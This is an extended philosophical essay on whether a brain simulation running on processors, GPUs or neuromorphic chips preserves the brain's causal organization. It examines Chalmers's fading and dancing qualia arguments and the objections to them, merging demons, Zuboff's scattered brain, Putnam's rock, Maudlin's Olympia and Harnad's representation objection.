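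Some interventions on this machinery have clearer biological counterparts than changing T. Changing a ring-buffer slot is like adding or blocking a signal on its way to a neuron. In the simulator described in *Routing brain traffic*, each connection has its own record in memory, which includes the address of the target neuron's ring buffer. Changing that address is like connecting the sending neuron to a different target.

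When the work is spread over many processors, it no longer all passes through a single register. Each core has its own registers and program counter, so many simulated neurons can change at the same time. But a core that handles many neurons still has to update them in turn, using the same registers.

The routes between cores also differ from the connections in the brain. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a simulator for a chip with many cores, each with its own memory. The simulator divides the neurons into groups and assigns each group to several cores. It packs the spikes from each source group into a buffer, which it sends to every target group. Within a target group, each core receives spikes from only one source group and uses a lookup table to find the connections those spikes affect.

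The machine therefore differs from the brain in two ways. A neuron with inputs from several groups receives them through several cores, although the model contains only one receiving neuron. The buffers also carry spike data to cores that have no target for it, so physical signals travel between parts of the machine that have no corresponding connection in the simulated network. These signals do not affect the simulated neurons there, because the lookup finds no connection.

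A graphics processor (GPU) has many small processing units, and groups of them carry out the same instruction at the same time on different data. A GPU can therefore change many simulated neurons together, but one instruction is a common cause of all their changes. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes a simulator that uses the fact that populations of neurons are often local, and sends messages directly between the computers that need to communicate. If a brain region's neurons share a GPU, some of the physical traffic between machines will follow the connections between regions, but influences between neurons inside each GPU will still pass through shared circuits.

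Neuromorphic chips imitate neural networks in their design. According to *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023), data move through such a chip as determined by the network's connections, whereas instructions control how data move between registers and memory in an ordinary processor. The chip's causal graph could be much closer to the brain's than that of a conventional computer running the same model, even if both produced the same spikes.

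### The same facts, read twice

A defender of simulation can accept every row of the intervention table. Chalmers suggests treating a programmable computer as a CSA with adjustable parameters, which implements different CSAs under different settings. On this view the program is a setting, so changing XOR to AND makes the machine implement a different CSA. That doesn't show that the machine failed to implement the circuit before the change. The dependences in the trace are also physical, because the charge in cell Y affects the charge that ends up in cell X.

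The intermediate steps need not be a problem for the defender either. In a comment on Smythe's post *Algorithmic Causality*, a reader called James of Seattle argues that a causal topology groups many small causes into larger mechanisms and ignores what happens inside each one. Two systems can share a topology in which state 1 leads to state 3 and state 3 leads to state 5, even if one gets from 1 to 3 in two stages and the other in three.

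He then imagines changing a brain one piece at a time. First, a robot that gets its instructions from a central computer replaces a neuron. A second robot, controlled by the same computer, replaces another. A register in the computer then takes over the link between the two robots, and eventually calculations in the computer replace the robots themselves. He asks at which step the causal topology is supposed to have changed.

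Smythe accepts that a network of artificial neurons could have a brain's causal topology, because each artificial neuron does the job of one part of the original brain, but he denies that a program running on a computer has it. *Algorithmic Causality* gives the example of a few lines of code that add two numbers and increase a counter unless the sum is zero. The same lines might be counting how often an OR operation fails, and Smythe argues that only the programmer's intentions determine which higher-level pattern the code has.

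This argument is weak when applied to the dependences in the trace, because setting Y changes the next X whatever the programmer intended. But it may still be open to interpretation which computation those dependences amount to.

In *failed states part 3* (2019), Smythe makes a different argument. He claims that each step in the description of a brain matches one step of what the brain does, whereas each step of a simulation takes many machine operations. This overstates the contrast, because a single spike also involves many molecular events. But the molecules that produce one neuron's spike belong mostly to that neuron, while the processor uses the same circuits to simulate different neurons.

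The critic can use this sharing to make a more precise objection. If an experimenter held the program and the clock fixed, all three of the circuit's dependences would remain. But holding the register fixed throughout a step would break all three, because every influence passes through it. In a circuit with separate wires, holding one wire at a fixed voltage breaks only the link that wire carries.

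The defender's best answer is that the register belongs to one link at one moment and to another a few clock cycles later. If the experimenter holds the register fixed only during instructions 2 and 3, the next x no longer depends on y, but the next y still depends on x and u as it should. So the machine has separate links if the same hardware can count as different parts at different times, but not if separate links need separate hardware.

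## Why would the same causal organization bring the same mind?

A processor's shared register matters to the debate about minds only if minds depend on causal organization. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) gives two arguments that conscious experience depends on it, a claim he calls the principle of organizational invariance.

Some opponents of the principle think a system could have a person's causal organization but no qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Ned Block's example is the population of China, organized so that people interact in the pattern of a brain's neurons. Other opponents think the system could have inverted qualia, so that it experiences blue where the person experiences red, even though it sorts and names colours in the same way.

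Chalmers grants that both kinds of system are conceivable, but he doubts the laws of nature allow them. He doesn't trust intuition on this point. It seems odd that a nation could have an experience, but just as odd that 10¹¹ neurons can. So he supposes that the laws do allow such systems and works out what would follow.

### Fading qualia

Suppose a robot has exactly the causal organization of a conscious person, but has no experiences because its parts are silicon chips. We could then turn the person into such a robot in small steps. First, a chip replaces one neuron. It takes in the electrical and chemical signals the neuron would have received, computes the neuron's response and converts the result back into electrical and chemical signals. The other neurons carry on as before. A second chip then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and a direct digital connection replaces the converters between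 the two chips. The silicon region grows in this way until no neurons are left. The system has the same body and behaves the same way at every stage.

Chalmers imagines that the person is at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a noisy crowd and a throbbing headache. The robot at the other end of the series is in the same situation but feels nothing. Somewhere between the two, the experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.

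If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip could wipe out a whole field of experience, and swapping the two back and forth would turn it on and off. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Small causes do sometimes have large effects, but he points out that in those cases intermediate causes still have intermediate effects.

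If the experience faded, someone halfway along the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink where the original person saw bright red. Joe would hear only a distant rumble and feel only a twinge in his head. But because his causal organization is the same as the original person's, he would still talk about the bright uniforms and complain about the noise. If beliefs depend on how a system functions, he would also believe what he says. Joe would then be conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about almost all of his own experiences.

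Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the robot is conscious. Experience does fade when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes too. Some blind people insist that they can see, but their ability to form beliefs is impaired, and Joe's is not.

Searle describes a different outcome, in which the patient realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the system could not form this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did when the patient had his ordinary beliefs, and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did.

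Some writers present the replacement argument as a simple induction. In the version that *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) criticizes, one replacement makes no difference to consciousness, so a series of replacements makes none either. Similar reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Chalmers's argument doesn't have this weakness, because he allows that many small replacements could add up to a large change. He then argues that the intermediate cases would be too strange to accept.

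### Dancing qualia

The fading argument doesn't rule out inverted qualia. If the person sees red and the robot sees blue, the systems in between could see intermediate colours that are just as vivid and easy to tell apart. None of them would be badly wrong about their experiences, so Chalmers needs another argument.

Suppose silicon replaces the brain in ten equal stages, and an experience of red has become one of blue by the end. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. So the experiences at two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably, although at most a tenth of the brain differs between them.

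Chalmers then imagines a silicon version of that tenth installed next to the neural version, with a switch between them. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, which keeps their states matched, but only one at a time sends signals back. Flipping the switch should change the person's experience from red to blue, and flipping it repeatedly should make the colours "dance". But the causal organization is the same in both positions, so the person would show no surprise and form no new belief, even while staring at an apple and paying full attention to its colour. Chalmers finds this even harder to accept than Joe's situation, because the change is sudden and happens while the person is looking.

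He adds that the molecules in our brains change all the time while the brain's functions stay the same. If a change of material could alter experience without our noticing, our own qualia might be dancing now. We normally dismiss this idea because we think we would notice.

Chalmers also imagines doing the experiment on himself. He is sure he would report a constant red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. However, he would give the same report if his qualia had switched back and forth, so the result couldn't show which theory was right.

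He admits some gaps in the argument. The replaced part can't be too large, because replacing half a brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument also allows very slight differences in experience, such as between neighbouring shades of red. A circuit that ran much faster or slower than the brain wouldn't work as a replacement, although one could run the experiment on a version of the system at a matching speed.

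Even if both arguments succeed, they support organizational invariance only as a law of nature, because fading and dancing qualia don't seem to involve a contradiction. The arguments also start from the fact that human brains are conscious, which Chalmers thinks we know from experience and could not deduce from a physical description of the brain.

### Could a healthy person be so wrong?

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, argue that the dancing argument confuses having one's experience change with noticing the change. They call the subject CarboBob when his neural visual cortex is in use and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees an apple as red, and after the switch SiliBob sees it as blue. To notice the change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue with a memory of red. But remembering a colour, they suggest, uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing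 it, and those mechanisms are now silicon. SiliBob therefore remembers the apple as blue and notices no change.

They also imagine a switch that destroys the whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new brain would have the same experiences whether or not there had been an old one, so we wouldn't expect it to notice a difference. They think the same is true of the original experiment.

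The best reply is that this explanation moves the mistake from perception to memory. SiliBob is right about what he sees now but wrong about what he saw a second ago, even though he was looking straight at it and nine-tenths of his brain is unchanged. That is still a strange failure in a healthy person, but less strange than being wrong about a present experience. The objection therefore weakens the dancing argument considerably, but it does not affect the fading argument, because Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

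The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects to both arguments because they rely too much on self-knowledge. Some people say their experience is always full of detail, including background sounds and the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a real disagreement about experience, so at least some healthy people must be badly wrong about their own. People can also miss large changes in front of them, such as when the person they are talking to is replaced by someone else after a short interruption.

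A defender can reply that people can learn to notice these things. Someone who missed a change can find it when told where to look, whereas Joe couldn't notice his however carefully he tried. This difference exists because Chalmers's example requires Joe to function exactly like the original person. Schwitzgebel compares the dancing scenario to one in which a brain in a vat receives exactly the signals it would get from a normal body. If the parts of the brain that handle introspection receive the same signals before and after the switch, it isn't surprising that they detect no change.

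Block makes a related point, which Mogensen discusses. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he functions as well as the original person. But if Joe's experience has faded, his introspection is failing badly, and anyone who denies that this is a defect assumes that only functioning matters.

These objections show that the rule "rational people can tell what they are experiencing" is weaker evidence than Chalmers suggests. At best, we know the rule from people whose brains consist entirely of neurons. The argument is supposed to establish, in part, whether it would also hold for someone whose brain was half silicon.

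### Experience without a sharp boundary

Mogensen accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that conscious people can judge their own experiences accurately. He denies that Joe must have a faded experience.

Suppose having a certain experience is the same thing as having a certain pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has the original vivid experience, though he definitely has no other. So he never sees pale pink while calling it bright red. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the metal of a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else.

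This response needs a further assumption, because the replacement could start with all the neurons that handle vision. Joe might then keep his hearing and his headache but lose his visual experience, while insisting that he could see. To rule this out, Mogensen assumes holism, the view that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole. On this view, Joe can't definitely lose his visual experience while definitely keeping the rest. Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it with some caveats, so he can't easily object to it.

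Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On that view, one particular replacement would end Joe's experience. Mogensen argues that even this needn't be mysterious. If someone repeatedly writes a sentence about bright yellow socks in ever fainter pencil, the socks in the sentence stay bright until the sentence becomes illegible. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience could weaken while its content stayed vivid until the end.

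The obvious reply is that experience can't have borderline cases, because there is either something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Chalmers finds this intuitive. Mogensen answers that this reply comes close to begging the question, since anyone who thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity should expect "consciousness" to be as vague as "brain activity".

A better reply is to ask why the meaning of "brain activity" should affect whether an experience exists. A law of nature that depended on how many neurons a thing needs to count as a brain would be just as arbitrary as one with a sudden cut-off. But someone who thinks that experience is brain activity, in the way that water is H₂O, doesn't need a separate law to connect them. Mogensen's response is therefore much stronger for people who already hold that view. He notes that it would also work for other theories on which consciousness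 needs living matter, such as the biological naturalism that Seth discusses in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

### Does the argument assume too much about chips?

Perhaps no chip could do everything a neuron does. Mogensen associates Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao with the idea that only systems of neurons and similar cells could have a brain's fine-grained organization. If so, the replacement series would be impossible, and Chalmers might seem to beg the question by assuming it is possible.

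Chalmers replies that the principle only covers systems with the same organization. If silicon can't reproduce what a neuron does, then no silicon system has the brain's organization, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. If nothing except a brain could have a brain's organization, the principle would be true but useless for arguing that computers can be conscious. Its relevance to simulations depends on whether a chip or a program can reproduce everything a neuron does that affects other neurons.

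Assuming that a silicon chip can be equivalent to a neuron doesn't by itself beg the question about consciousness. The chip only has to affect the rest of the brain in the same way as the neuron, and someone who thinks that silicon can't support experience can accept that a chip could do this.

### From a network of chips to one demon

If the fading argument succeeds, it gives a reason to think that the system at the end of the series, a network with one chip for each neuron, is conscious. Each chip has its own state, works out its own response and sends its own signals to the others. An ordinary computer, however, has no separate device for each neuron. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel leaves open the possibility that consciousness requires many processes running in parallel, and that fast serial processing wouldn't be enough even if it produced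 the same result.

Chalmers tries to bridge this gap in his reply to Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment Searle uses to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. Defenders of AI often reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person following the rules doesn't. Searle finds this absurd, and the debate usually gets stuck there.

Chalmers tries to overcome this with the demons who replace a brain's neurons and then merge until only one demon is left. His fullest account is in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where the brain belongs to a Chinese speaker looking at a red apple. When one demon replaces two neighbouring demons, it keeps a slip of paper at each location to record that neuron's state. It updates each slip using signals from neighbouring demons and the state of the other slip. The last demon rushes around the skull, updating billions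 of slips.

Chalmers argues that the causal organization stays the same throughout. If the last system had no experience, or a different one, there would be fading or dancing qualia at some stage in between. He concludes that the demon and the slips together see the apple and understand Chinese. The demon alone has neither experience, and a simple lookup table could do its job.

In another version of Searle's example, the person memorizes all the rules and symbols. Chalmers thinks there would then be two minds in one head. In his view, the person would not share the Chinese speaker's experiences, just as they would not share those of an ant that crawled into their skull.

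Chalmers applies the same reasoning to an ordinary computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Each neuron has a memory location, and he holds that the causal patterns among the voltages at these locations mirror those among the neurons. The processor plays the demon's role, so the argument that the simulation is conscious depends on the mergers as well as on the original replacement of neurons.

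### What a merger has to preserve

It isn't enough for a merged demon to give the same outputs as the two demons it replaces. The two-variable circuit, whose next x is y and whose next y is x XOR u, can show why in an original example. Suppose that one demon handles x, another handles y, and only the value of y goes to the rest of the system. A single demon could replace them and produce exactly the same outputs in at least three ways:

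| Record-keeping | What the demon does at each step | Do the slips affect each other? |
|---|---|---|
| One slip with a letter for each of the four states | Looks up the next letter in a table | There is only one slip |
| Two slips, P and Q, which start with the values of y and x | Combines u with Q at odd steps and with P at even steps, using XOR, and sends out the result | No |
| One slip for x and one for y | Copies the old y onto the x slip and writes the old x XOR u on the y slip | Yes |

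The slips P and Q work because each y depends on the y from two steps earlier. If both slips start at 0 and u stays at 1, the demon sends out 1, 1, 0, 0, just as the circuit does. But changing one slip never affects the other, whereas in the circuit a change to x affects the next y, which affects the x after that.

We could interpret slips P and Q as taking turns representing x and y. The circuit's rules would then hold, but x's influence on y would just be a slip's influence on its own later contents. So keeping two records isn't enough to preserve the interaction. Each record must keep representing the same part, and its next value must depend on the other record in the right way.

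Chalmers's description of the merger meets this condition, because his demon keeps a slip for each neuron and uses each slip to update the other. The condition is important because we can't use the fading and dancing arguments to tell whether a merger breaks it. All three demons send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person would act the same if we switched between a pair of neurons and the one-slip demon.

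If unchanged behaviour were enough to show that experience was unchanged, we could replace larger and larger regions with lookup tables until a single table had replaced the whole brain, and the argument would show that the table was conscious. But Chalmers thinks that such a table might have no mind, so he can't rely on behaviour alone. He also needs the causal organization to stay the same, because that is his reason for thinking that the person's beliefs don't change. The thought experiments can therefore show what follows if merging demons preserves the organization, but not that merging them does preserve it.

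This lets someone who objects to merging the demons make a reply that isn't available to someone who objects to the chips. Joe keeps the original person's beliefs because his organization hasn't changed, so if his experience faded, his beliefs about it would be false. If merging demons does change the organization, the beliefs could fade along with the experience. A half-merged system would keep talking about a bright red apple, but it might have less and less of a mind, and so fewer beliefs that could be false. Its sensible conversation wouldn't rule this out, since a lookup table could produce the same conversation.

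### Do the slips of paper interact?

The best argument that the slips interact is that changing one changes what the demon writes on the next. Chalmers describes this as a causal relation that passes through the demon, and it is hard to deny that there is one. Neurons also influence one another through intermediaries, since most synapses release chemicals that cross a small gap, so an intermediary doesn't by itself rule out interaction.

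But the demon does more than carry signals. Before the mergers, each neuron has its own demon, which stores the neuron's state, works out its response and sends the result. Afterwards, each slip only stores a state, and the single demon works out every response. A neuron or a chip responds without further help when it receives the right signals, but a slip of paper does not.

So a slip alone doesn't do the same local job as the neuron it represents. The slip and the demon do that job together, and the same demon is also part of every other neuron's replacement. Chalmers comments that a lookup table could replace the demon, which shows that the demon's own mind is irrelevant. But the table would have to contain the rules for every neuron in the brain, which shows how much the demon contributes.

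A defender can say that each part consists of a slip and the demon while the demon is working on that slip. The parts would then take turns using the same demon, much as the links between simulated variables take turns using a processor's register. This division is consistent, but someone who thinks that a brain's organization requires separate parts will say that the mergers have removed them. The replacement argument gives no reason to prefer one division over the other.

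### Zuboff's scattered brain

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) also describes changing a brain in small steps, but ends in absurdity. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by stimulating its neurons. A drunken watchman accidentally splits the brain in two. The scientists plan to join the halves with wires, until someone points out that signals would take slightly longer to cross. They decide instead to attach programmed cartridges that give each half the impulses it would have received from the other. Neither half then has to wait for signals from the other, so the halves can be in different laboratories and even run on different days.

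A thousand years later, each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and attendant. One attendant, Spoilar, realizes that if the neurons don't need to affect each other, a single neuron could stand in for all others of its type. It might even need to fire only once. Neurons of every type are already firing in everyone's head, so every possible experience would be happening anyway. Spoilar's own experiences would then be no evidence that he had a brain, and the theory behind the project would undermine itself.

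A scientist called Cassander has objected since the wires were introduced. He asks whether an experience might require the parts of the brain to be close together, to cause one another's activity or to fire at the same time. His colleagues always reply that the change makes no difference to the neurons, and that the brain would report the usual experience if they connected a mouth to it. This is uncomfortably similar to Chalmers's claim that a person couldn't notice the switch to silicon. The story shows that such replies can seem to justify almost any change.

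Organizational invariance gives Chalmers a principled reason to accept the wires but not the cartridges. If wires join the two halves, a change in one half still affects the other, so the brain's causal topology is preserved apart from the small delay. The cartridges destroy that topology because they send each half the same programmed impulses whatever the other half does.

Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who published *The Story of a Brain* in their anthology *The Mind's I*, argue that somebody would have to fill the cartridges by recording or calculating what each half of the brain would have sent to the other. They compare this to a company that sends out similar cartridges for televisions during a strike, with ten channels of realistic programmes that somebody would still have to make. They also compare Spoilar's conclusion to the idea that we could replace all books by printing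 the alphabet once, which would provide the letters but not the arrangement that makes them into books.

Chalmers's demon passes the test that the cartridges fail, because it reads the slips before it writes, so changing one slip still changes the others. If organization consists only of such dependencies, the demon preserves it just as wires do. But a wire carries signals between two particular neurons, and the neurons respond to them on their own. Someone who thinks the parts of a mind must act on one another in this way can accept every chip in Chalmers's series and still object to the first merger.

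## Is the match between computer and brain only an interpretation?

The demon's slips of paper match the brain only if each slip stands for a particular neuron, and people decide which neuron each slip stands for. Programmers likewise choose which address in a computer's memory holds each neuron's voltage. Some critics conclude that the match between a simulation and a brain exists only in the minds of people who interpret the machine.

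The claim that the match is only an interpretation can mean two things. According to the triviality objection, the match is too easy to find, because if we could interpret physical states however we liked, a rock would match the brain as well as a computer does. According to the representation objection, the simulation describes the brain's causal relations but doesn't have them, just as a weather model describes a storm without producing any wind.

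### Putnam's rock

Searle claims that the wall behind him implements WordStar, an early word processor. Sprevak explains that a wall typically contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, so some pattern of activity in it almost certainly has the same structure as the activity in a computer running the program. Searle doesn't identify the pattern, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), gives a method for finding one in almost any object.

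Suppose an automaton has three states and no input, and goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Now watch a rock for six minutes. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. We can therefore group together all the states it passes through in the first minute and call the group s₁, do the same for the second minute, and so on up to s₆. Then we choose what the groups stand for:

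| Rock's state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| An automaton that stops at C | A | B | C | C | C | C |

On the first reading, "the rock is in A" means that it is in s₁ or s₄, so the rock goes through the states in the right order. On the second reading, the same rock implements a different automaton during the same six minutes. This method works for any finite automaton without inputs.

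If this is right, computation can't explain why people have minds and rocks don't. Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that a human and a rock would then have the same functional organization. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* replies that a list of consecutive whole numbers could replace the rock. We could pair each step of a computation with the next number on the list, but the pairing would only list the steps.

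Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out "s₁ or s₄", so he doesn't rely on the objection that it isn't a real physical state. Sprevak adds that ordinary computers also use states of this kind, since a computer can store a 1 as many different electrical conditions in many different components.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only a single run of the automaton, not the automaton itself. The rule that A leads to B covers every occasion on which the system might be in A. But if a lorry had driven past during the second minute, the rock's atoms would have moved differently, and it might have entered a state outside all six groups. The rock also has nothing that corresponds to rules the run doesn't use. If the automaton has a fourth state, D, that leads to A but is never reached in the run, the recipe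 doesn't match D to any state of the rock.

Putnam considered an objection about counterfactuals but dismissed it because he thought claims about what would have happened depend on a vague notion of which possible worlds are most like ours. Chalmers answers that he requires the system to go from A to B however it came to be in A, just as a law of gravity holds whatever the circumstances, and that this doesn't involve comparing worlds.

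In his original essay, Chalmers relied mainly on this reply. By 1996 he had found a way round it. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where someone sets it. A wristwatch and a knob would do. The automaton with the extra state D then fits as follows:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
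|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | C | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | D | A | B | C | A |

The clock always moves the system one place to the right, so it goes from any place labelled A to one labelled B, and from D to A. Passing lorries don't affect this. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the system would have begun in D and followed the rules from there. As long as the clock doesn't run out, the rock, clock and dial together satisfy every rule, including the ones they never use.

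Chalmers accepts this result and attributes it to the automaton's lack of inputs. Without inputs, an automaton can only follow a chain of states until it repeats, and almost anything can do that. But a mind could have gone through different states if the world had been different. He remarks that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he did, but it would not be a cognitive system.

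Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. Putnam admits that a rock can't produce the right outputs in response to inputs, but he argues that any system that does so implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers shows that this is true of any system with a dial and a record of all its past inputs. The two-variable circuit, in which the next x is y and the next y is x XOR u, illustrates this if we treat its four states as unstructured labels. Suppose a clerk writes each value of u on a strip of paper. We can let a blank strip stand for (0, 0), "1" for (0, 1), "1 1" for (1, 1), and every other list for the state the circuit would reach after those inputs. Each new input then takes the strip to the correct next state, although the only change is that the list gets longer.

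Chalmers gives the example of a device that outputs 0 for every input. If it also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements an automaton that laboriously tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. He calls this quite counterintuitive. If minds depended on automata of this kind, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states, provided each carried a video camera and a dial.

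### Why parts make a difference

The strip of paper fails for a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), which requires x and y to be separate parts. Suppose we use one strip for x and another for y, and the clerk writes each input on both. The next x has to depend on y, but nothing on the first strip depends on the second. Using two strips works only if the clerk also copies the whole of each strip onto the other at every step, so that each contains a record of everything that has happened to both.

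Both strips then at least double in length at every step. After 100 steps they are more than 10³⁰ times their original length. For three parts, Chalmers calculates a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷. For a simulated brain in which each neuron has about a thousand inputs, each record would grow about a thousandfold per step. With steps of 0.1 ms, one record would contain more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe in less than three milliseconds of simulated time.

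Chalmers therefore thinks that no physically possible system could implement a complex CSA in this trivial way. He admits that a system too large to be physically possible would still satisfy his definition, which he thinks should exclude it. He suggests requiring that a single uniform mechanism produce each transition, but leaves the details open. An ordinary processor would do well by this standard because it uses the same circuits for every XOR operation.

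Sprevak isn't convinced that CSAs solve the problem. He agrees that the parts of a computation should correspond to independent parts of the system, and considers this the most important element of Chalmers's account. But he thinks Chalmers hasn't explained what makes parts independent. Chalmers requires each part to have a distinct physical region, but Sprevak argues that a system can implement a CSA without this. For example, radio signals at different frequencies can share the same space, and some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury and distinguished the pulses by their timing.

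Sprevak also argues that having distinct regions isn't enough. If we divide a rock into regions that touch, apply Putnam's recipe to each one, and count whatever happens at the borders as inputs and outputs, he says the rock implements any CSA with that number of parts. He adds that the result isn't hard to extend to what would have happened in other circumstances.

This last step is doubtful. If region 2 had been in a different state, region 1 would also have had to go to a different state, one that the mapping had already assigned to the right value. Region 1 would need a separate, reliable response to every relevant combination, the same requirement that made the number of strips of paper grow so quickly. Since matter may vary continuously, a rock could perhaps store these differences in ever smaller details of its state, but then the slightest disturbance would scramble them and make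 the transitions unreliable. Sprevak has shown that "distinct region" is a poor definition of an independent part, but he hasn't shown that rocks respond reliably to every relevant combination, as a working circuit does.

Sprevak also asks what kind of relation a mapping is. If it depends on minds, then so does implementation, and explaining minds by computation would be circular. He compares implementation with measurement, which also maps physical things to abstract ones. The comparison seems to help Chalmers, because people choose whether to weigh stones in pounds or kilograms, but their choice doesn't affect which stone is heavier.

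Sprevak identifies the parts of a computation by what they represent. Chalmers deliberately keeps representation out of his definition because philosophers understand it less well than causation, and he wants computation to help explain the mind. Sprevak also complains that combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) leave out too much of a computer's architecture, but one can accept this and still deny that a rock implements every computation.

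### Olympia and the unused machinery

Chalmers's reply to Putnam relies heavily on what a system would do in situations that never occur. Tim Maudlin, in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), argues that this causes trouble for anyone who thinks experience depends on computation. He imagines a machine called Olympia, which carries out one run of a program by a fixed routine and has standby machinery that would take over if anything were different.

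We can build a small Olympia for the two-variable circuit. While u stays at 1, the circuit goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back. A turning cylinder with pegs, like the one in a music box, could move two levers through these positions without either lever affecting the other. We then add a real copy of the circuit and a sensor that checks the levers and the input before each step. If the levers leave the sequence or u is no longer 1, the sensor disconnects the cylinder and the copy takes over. The combined machine would go to the correct next state from any state and with any input, so it satisfies the whole table, even though the copy never moves while the cylinder is driving the levers.

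Then someone jams the copy with a piece of wood. The levers move exactly as before, but the machine no longer satisfies the table. If the machine were implementing a conscious brain, its experience would apparently depend on whether a piece of wood was blocking an idle mechanism. Maudlin thinks blocking idle machinery couldn't change or remove an experience, and he concludes that the mind isn't based on computation.

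The puzzle also arises for ordinary simulations and living brains. If a simulated neuron never reaches its threshold during a run, a programmer could disable the instructions for its spike without changing any of the simulated voltages. In a living brain, a drug could likewise block a synapse that was going to stay silent anyway. Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument in a note to his 1996 paper but says only that it needs a thorough treatment of its own.

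The philosopher Colin Klein gives one answer in *Dispositional Implementation Solves the Superfluous Structure Problem* (2008). On his account, computing is an activity that depends on the dispositions of the material that carries it out. A system can run a program on some inputs without being able to handle all of them, so it doesn't need the idle structure, and jamming that structure makes no difference. The drawback is that we can no longer dismiss Putnam's rock merely because it has nothing corresponding to the unused rules. We have to say instead that nothing in the rock is disposed to produce even the transitions it goes through, since they depend on whatever happens to reach it from outside.

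Another answer starts from what moves the levers. During the scripted run the cylinder moves both of them, and neither affects the other. Because of the standby copy, the levers would have followed the table if the run had departed from the script, but the dependences in the table don't produce the next state. One can therefore deny that Olympia had the circuit's organization even before the wood went in. This requires more than Chalmers's definition does, because each value must be produced by the values it depends on. A program running on an ordinary processor meets the requirement, since the charge in the cell for y produces the charge in the cell for x. This answer doesn't remove the puzzle about the silent synapse.

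### Storms, furnaces and planets

The representation objection doesn't depend on strange mappings. Searle and others point out that nobody expects a computer model of a hurricane to be a hurricane, and ask why a model of a mind should be a mind.

Harnad develops the comparison in most detail. In a simulation of the solar system, nothing orbits anything or exerts the gravity of a planet. The computer has its own causal structure, but Harnad considers it the wrong one because the computer obeys the differential equations of computer hardware, not those of planets. It mirrors the planets only formally, meaning that people can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for them. Similarly, the equation x² + y² = r² captures what all circles have in common, but it isn't round. A computed heart, unlike a synthetic one, pumps no blood, however accurate the model.

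Harnad thinks we would never make this mistake about planets because we can see whether something moves. But only the person who has a feeling can observe it, so a computer that only behaves as if it feels something looks the same from outside as one that really feels it.

Chalmers replies that a simulation lacks only the properties that are not organizational invariants, such as being a hurricane. The program that simulates the two-variable circuit counts to four, just as the circuit does, and it would be odd to say that it only represents counting. So we can't infer from hurricanes that a simulation never has the property it models, because that depends on whether the property is an organizational invariant.

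The point about differential equations has the same limitation, because physical differences matter only when the property in question depends on them. A relay version of the circuit obeys different equations from a transistor version, but both count to four. A plastic heart differs physically from a living one in many ways, and Harnad still accepts that it pumps.

To answer Chalmers's reply, Harnad therefore needs a reason to class feeling with heating and pumping. He suggests, in a view he calls dynamism, that some physical properties may be essential to feeling, though they needn't be specifically biological, like the chemistry of neurons. His main reason is that a robot can't see or move by computation alone, because it needs real sensors and moving parts. He suspects that much of what the brain does is also sensorimotor throughout, with no separable, purely computational core. He accepts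 that this is an empirical question, and that a robot with such a core might be able to do everything a person can.

Even then, Harnad says, the robot might feel nothing. He thinks the dancing qualia argument can't rule this out, because its premise would force the system to keep saying "I am feeling" even if a switch had turned feeling off. Harnad is right that the system's reports can't settle the matter, but Chalmers's argument rests on how strange it would be for a healthy person not to notice the change, rather than on those reports.

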